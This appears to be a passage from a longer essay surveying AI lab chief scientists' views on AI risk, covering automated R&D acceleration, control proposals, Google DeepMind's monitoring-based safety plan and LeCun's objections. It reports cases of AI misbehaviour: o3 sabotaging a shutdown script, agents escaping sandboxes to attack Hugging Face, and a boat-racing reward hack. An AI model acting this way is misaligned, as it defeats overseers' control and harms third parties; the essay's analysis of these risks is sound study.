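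Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress would mean a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each used to contribute one unit a year and the total doubles from two to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which is three times their earlier rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes the two matter equally, in a formula that takes the square root of each. Tripling the rate of discovery therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that methods are improving two to three times as fast, which implies four to nine times the labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally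 put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Her conclusion is sensitive to the starting figure. When METR included models from other developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. By the same arithmetic, the lower figure implies a little over three times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The measurements also rely heavily on tasks with clear answers, so progress in the judgement that research requires may be slower.

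Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to list its shares and describes the report as commissioned by the company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

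On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own policy's threshold for a doubling of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR thought Anthropic might have been late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

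The figures support Kaplan's view that the question is pressing, at least at Anthropic. They don't show that a model can yet design and train a better one without human help, and Google's result is a reason to doubt that every lab is equally close.

### Hassabis and international control

Demis Hassabis said he became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026 because AGI was near. This makes sense if the long-range questions AGI raises need someone's full attention. But the move also meant that he handed over daily control of Google's most capable models just when, by his own account, decisions about them were becoming most important.

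Hassabis has been fairly consistent about the dangers. In February 2026 he told the BBC that his two main worries, which Kaplan shares, were people using AI to do harm and people losing control of systems as they become more powerful and autonomous. He doesn't put a number on the chance of catastrophe, but in 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "definitely non-zero".

In 2022 Hassabis told DeepMind's podcast that as AGI approached, developers should pause their efforts to improve performance and study their systems in minute detail, perhaps proving things about them mathematically. In January 2026 he added a condition, telling Bloomberg at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He also said he would prefer a somewhat slower pace. When the BBC asked whether he could slow things down himself, he replied that Google DeepMind was only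 one player among many. Kaplan makes the same argument, as does Pachocki when he calls for slowdowns. It gives all three a reason to want an agreement, but also to keep building until one exists.

Hassabis has described the agreement he wants in more detail than the others have. In 2025 he proposed an international research centre, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, for the last stages of AGI development. A second body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would watch for unsafe projects, and a third, something like a technical United Nations, would help decide how countries use the systems.

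The research centre would require companies to share work that each hopes to profit from, and countries to share it with rivals. Inspection would also be difficult. Much of the danger Kaplan describes would arise inside a lab before it released anything, so inspectors would need to see unreleased models and internal research. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that this kind of access is possible, but an inspectorate could hardly let the companies it inspects redact its evidence.

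Governments have so far agreed to much less. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, rejected global governance of AI. The White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. If he is right, Hassabis's plan addresses the harder part of the problem, and a waiting period for only American labs would not be enough.

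### Legg's forecast and Google DeepMind's safety plan

Around 2010, Shane Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In December 2025 he said on the company's podcast that he still saw an even chance of "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, by that year. He expects "full AGI", which could also match the most exceptional human achievements, to take some years longer.

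In January 2026 Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to come up with a theory like general relativity, which is closer to Legg's full AGI. By the same standard, Hassabis may be more optimistic than Legg, although his forecast sounds later.

Legg was also early to treat AI as a threat to human survival. In a 2011 interview published on LessWrong, he called it the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen, and said nobody had a good estimate of the probability. He signed the 2023 extinction statement.

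The fullest account of the precautions he supports is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Legg wrote with Rohin Shah and other colleagues at Google DeepMind in April 2025. They divide the risks by their cause:

- Misuse, when a person deliberately gets an AI to do harm that its developer didn't intend.
- Misalignment, when the AI knowingly does something its developer wouldn't want.
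- Mistakes, when the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks, when harm comes from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault.

The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It proposes limiting misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting who can use those abilities and protecting the weights from theft. For misalignment, it proposes using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It also proposes that labs treat their own models like employees who might be disloyal, with limited permissions and constant monitoring, as a second line of defence meant to hold even if the training has failed.

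The plan assumes that abilities will grow fairly smoothly as labs add computing power and research effort, so that people can test safeguards on weaker systems first. Legg and his co-authors recognise that automated research could still make progress very fast in calendar time. The stages they want to learn from might then pass in weeks. A waiting period like Anthropic's would help by giving evaluators some time with each model before labs used it to help build the next.

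The paper argues that technical safeguards need common standards, because otherwise a lab that takes precautions can lose ground to a competitor that doesn't. Such standards would be a more limited remedy than Hassabis's international bodies, and governments could adopt them sooner. They wouldn't settle Kaplan's question of whether to let AI train its successors, since labs could all meet the same standards and still move towards full automation.

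Kaplan, Hassabis and Legg all expect the important choices to come within a few years and fear both misuse and loss of control. They differ more in where they would intervene. Kaplan would watch for the point at which AI speeds up its own development, Legg would build layers of protection around each model, and Hassabis would put the final stages under international supervision. Only Kaplan's approach has begun to affect when a frontier lab uses its own models, so far for two weeks at a time.

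## LeCun's case against existential risk, and the chief scientists who say little about it

Yann LeCun rejects the fear that Kaplan, Hassabis and Legg share. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Yet he told the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will one day match people in every field. He thinks that language models, the basis of today's leading systems, can't reach that level, and that people will be able to control the systems that do. If he is right about language models, people have more time to prepare, but human-level AI will be safe only if he is also right about control.

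### What language models lack

LeCun's main complaint is that language models have no proper world model. The kind he wants is an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A system with such a model can plan by trying out sequences of actions inside the model and carrying out the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

A pure language model writes one token after another without searching for the best answer. LeCun concedes that newer systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search. He thinks systems should search among abstract descriptions of the world rather than strings of words.

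He also doubts that the training method will work beyond text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which one network, the encoder, turns the video into a description that leaves out unpredictable detail, and another predicts the next description. However, the encoder can learn to give every input the same description, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

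The best evidence for this approach comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose result best matched the picture. It moved unfamiliar objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories it had not been trained in. This is useful for robotics but far from human-level intelligence.

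LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea, and in July he told the RAISE conference that language models were a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. It has raised over $1 billion, Brown University (2026) reported after he spoke there in April. In that talk he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human level "complete BS". LeCun has a financial interest in this claim, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in the opposite one.

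The strongest evidence against him has since come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement at length. By his account, he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, including repeating a known construction a number of times that grew with the size of the problem, and near the end, he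 wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. That is a good reason not to call Claude an independent researcher, but a system that contributes new steps to such a proof is doing more than repeating what it has read.

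At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that current AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). After the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence) (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*).

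His criticism is stronger when applied to physical tasks. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, he says that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while millions of hours of recorded driving have not been enough to train an AI by imitation alone. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have prepared. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun goes too far when he calls language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors. Google DeepMind's RT-2, for example, used a model trained on text and images to control a robot arm in 2023.

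Even so, AI's weakness in the physical world does little to reassure people who fear recursive self-improvement, because AI research is mostly mathematics and software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't need physical skills either.

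### Whether errors compound

LeCun has a second argument against language models, which he put to a debate at New York University in March 2023. Suppose each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the model can't recover. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun said the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

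The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. Most tokens in an answer are nearly certain once the model has made a few important choices. If a 1,000-token answer contains only ten such choices, each with a 1% chance of error, it is right about 90% of the time. Models can also notice and correct mistakes. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate per token falls from 1% to 0.01%, and a 1,000-token answer is again right about 90% of the time. Accuracy still declines with length, falling to 37% at 10,000 tokens.

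A reliable checker raises the chance of success much more. If a task has 20 steps and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, the chance of getting all 20 right without checking is about one in a million. If a checker rejects each bad step and the system tries again, the system needs about 40 attempts in total, on average. Proof-checking software rejects bad steps in mathematics, and running a program catches some errors in code.

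The Riemann proof shows how much difference this makes. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers, Williams reports. Even at ten tokens a line, a language model could make only about four errors per billion tokens to have an even chance of writing the proof correctly in one uncorrected pass. Nobody would expect a language model to be that accurate, and it doesn't need to be if a checker can find its errors so that they can be corrected.

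The evidence from long software tasks is more mixed. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. In 2023, GPT-4 had the same success rate on tasks of around five minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's earlier results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task, which is LeCun's curve with minutes in place of tokens. On that curve, an agent that succeeds half the time at an eight-hour task would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks of about seven minutes.

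LeCun was therefore partly right about the problem but wrong that only a redesign could fix it. Errors remain a serious obstacle where nobody can easily check the work. LeCun and Manyika discuss this difference, and LeCun says that a computer can run a program or check a proof, but more often a person has to judge whether an answer was good. Whether an AI has acted by human values is also harder to check because it requires that kind of judgment.

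### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

LeCun's best-known argument about control, which does not depend on language models, is that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He made it in a 2019 Scientific American article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that evolution gave this drive to social animals, including humans, because it helped them survive and reproduce. A machine has no such history, so it would have the drive only if somebody built it in.

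The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without enjoying it. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for very different goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in a 2019 online debate, using the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. With that answer, LeCun largely gives up the argument from evolution, because safety now depends on whether the safeguards work.

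Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the reply some mathematical support in 2021. They proved that in a broad class of simplified decision problems, most possible goals favour actions that keep more options open, and being switched off usually removes options. The theorem applies only to perfect optimisers, and trained models don't optimise perfectly.

Experiments on real models are harder to interpret. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, had OpenAI's o3 solve a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the model was trying to complete its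 task under confusing instructions more than trying to survive, which fits LeCun's view. It is also a small example of what Omohundro predicted, since the task alone gave the model a reason to avoid shutdown.

LeCun explains the Hugging Face break-in without attributing any bad motive to the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, and he blamed OpenAI for putting them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company, a kind of harm an AI can cause without wanting power. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and doing so went against values OpenAI had tried to teach them.

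### Safety through objectives and guardrails

LeCun set out his own design in 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system would predict the results of each possible plan with its world model, score them, and carry out the plan with the lowest total cost. The cost of a predicted state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix and the system can't change. TC comes from a critic, a network that learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. For example, a household robot carrying a knife might save 5 units of cost by taking a short cut that brings the blade close to a child. If the designers have set the cost of that at 1,000, the robot takes the longer route.

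LeCun's design has an advantage over current training. A language model learns good behaviour from examples and may not apply it in a new situation, which worries Pachocki. LeCun's system would check every plan against its guardrails before acting, even in situations its designers never thought of.

But the designers must first write the guardrails. It is fairly easy to measure the distance between a blade and a child, but harder to measure whether a system is deceiving someone or quietly making itself hard to switch off. In 2025 LeCun proposed submission to humans and empathy as two of the built-in drives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already objected to the 2022 paper because nobody knows how to write such drives as code. A world model that discards detail may also discard the information a guardrail needs.

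The planner makes any mistake in the guardrails more dangerous, because it searches for whatever scores best. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The AI found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting targets, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race. A stronger planner would find more such loopholes.

LeCun treats these as ordinary engineering problems. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Engineers made jets reliable by testing them and learning from failures, without proving in advance that they would never crash. The comparison works well for systems that people can test and withdraw, but it is weaker for an AI that can recognise when it is being tested, or whose first serious failure can't be undone.

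LeCun thinks there will be time to learn, because AI improves gradually and in many fields, so an AI able to rule over people can't appear suddenly. Gradual progress can still surprise people. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as late as July 2026, and just before Alpöge announced one, their forecast was for 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't update their forecasts often.

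LeCun's reassurance about current models is also hard to reconcile with his criticism of them. 박 reports him saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Yet he told Manyika that fine-tuning never covers every unusual question, and that a model can fail badly on those it misses. In 2023 he said that such models could not be made controllable. If his criticism is right, fine-tuning for safety will leave the same gaps.

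### Slowdowns, open models and concentrated power

LeCun opposes slowing AI down and calls the idea of it taking over the world science fiction. He thinks warnings about AI do more damage than the technology itself. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and says they have left some high school students depressed. Such distress is real, and some employees of AI labs have sought counselling for it, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei is "deluded" and that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI safety, is "super toxic".

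LeCun worries most about a political danger, that a few companies will control AI. In October 2023, replying on X to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns about AI risk, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulation that would favour their own companies. He wrote that if the warnings from Tegmark and his allies succeeded, they would lead to this concentration of control, which he considered a catastrophe. LeCun expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If a few firms in one or two countries own all the assistants, he thinks those firms will influence what everyone reads and believes. His remedy is open models, which anyone can download, inspect and adapt to their own language and values.

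He also defends openness on scientific grounds. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that researchers who work in secret can fool themselves because nobody outside challenges their results. He adds that no small group will solve a problem as hard as human-level AI alone. He accepts that governments or companies might raise the threshold for publishing on safety or geopolitical grounds, but says this would slow them down.

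Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. In 2023 researchers working with Palisade removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. That model could do little serious harm, but the same method applied to a far more capable one might help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon. Open models reduce the danger that a few firms will hold all the power, but increase the danger that everyone else will misuse them. Which danger matters more depends on how capable the models are, so LeCun's case was stronger in 2023 than it is now. His warning still applies to Pachocki's and Hassabis's plans, because rules on who may train the strongest models could protect the companies that already have them.

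### Jeff Dean's narrower concerns

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August 2026, has mostly stayed out of this dispute. He told Google's Moonshot podcast in 2025 that he tends to avoid conversations about AGI, because people define it so differently that the difficulty of the problem varies "by factors of a trillion". This is a fair complaint about forecasts, but it doesn't settle the question of risk, since people can ask what a system might do without deciding whether it counts as AGI.

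His fullest statement on AI's effects is *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, which he wrote in 2024 with John Hennessy, the chairman of Alphabet, and seven others. They reject both heavy regulation and leaving AI to the market, and ask the people who build AI to work deliberately for the common good. They propose 18 milestones for research in areas such as employment, education and health care.

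The paper argues that AI's effect on jobs depends on demand. If AI makes a kind of work cheaper and people then want much more of it, as happened with programming, employment in that field can grow. If demand hardly changes, as with food, higher productivity means fewer workers. The paper therefore favors using AI in fields where demand would grow, and using it first to take over drudgery. In medicine and teaching, it prefers tools that work alongside professionals. It covers harms that societies can correct as they go, but not what to do about an AI that people can't correct.

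Dean has been more direct about misuse. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people might use models for misinformation and automated hacking, and that developers needed safeguards against both. He signed a 2018 pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026, when Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Dean wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the US constitution and discourages free expression. The next month he joined employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. Neither these positions nor his new company, Discovery Loop, shows how likely he thinks loss of control is, although the company aims to automate the kind of research that Kaplan thinks people should hesitate to hand over to AI.

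### Zhao, Simonyan and Yao

Shengjia Zhao has said very little publicly about AI risk. When Meta made him chief scientist, he wrote that he looked forward to "building asi [artificial superintelligence] and aligning it to empower people". He evidently regards alignment as part of the job, but he didn't say how hard he expects it to be or what Meta should do if it fails. He has no known public statement on extinction or on slowing AI development.

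Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said after the Riemann proof that superintelligence was arriving, that the coming year would be decisive, and that society should not hand itself over to AI, Imperatrice reports. Zhao may or may not share these views, so they should not be taken as his.

The same caution applies at Microsoft, where Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, does most of the talking. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He favours systems with limited independence, built for particular problems such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, over one system that can do anything. The next month he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that was at risk of escaping its makers' control. Suleyman named Karén Simonyan the team's chief scientist, but Simonyan did not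 write the essay that set out the idea.

Simonyan's public record is almost entirely technical. He helped develop an influential image-recognition network in 2014, and later worked on AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and on Chinchilla, the model that led researchers to revise Kaplan's scaling laws. He has made no known public statement on loss of control.

Yao Shunyu has written more, mostly about AI's usefulness. In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, he argued that researchers now have a general recipe for beating benchmarks (language pretraining, scale, and reasoning before acting) and that the harder task is choosing problems worth solving. He wrote that AI had beaten people at chess and passed law exams, yet the economy had barely changed. He blamed this partly on tests that give a model separate tasks and no human contact, whereas an employee deals with people and gets better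 with each job. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he said that AI had already begun to improve itself, and gave the example of Claude writing most of the code for Anthropic's own programming tool. He said he expected gradual change.

Yao's direct statements on risk are older and concern what agents can do by accident or misuse. ReAct, the 2022 method for which he is best known, has a language model alternate between reasoning and actions such as searching the web. He and his co-authors warned that connecting a model to the outside world could let it look up private information or take harmful actions, so they limited their experiments to two websites and gave the model no dangerous actions to choose from. In a 2023 paper on the design of language agents, he and three colleagues wrote that an agent able to rewrite its own code could damage itself as well as its surroundings. Yao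 has made no known public statement about extinction or people losing control of AI. A different researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and criticised Anthropic's statements about China.
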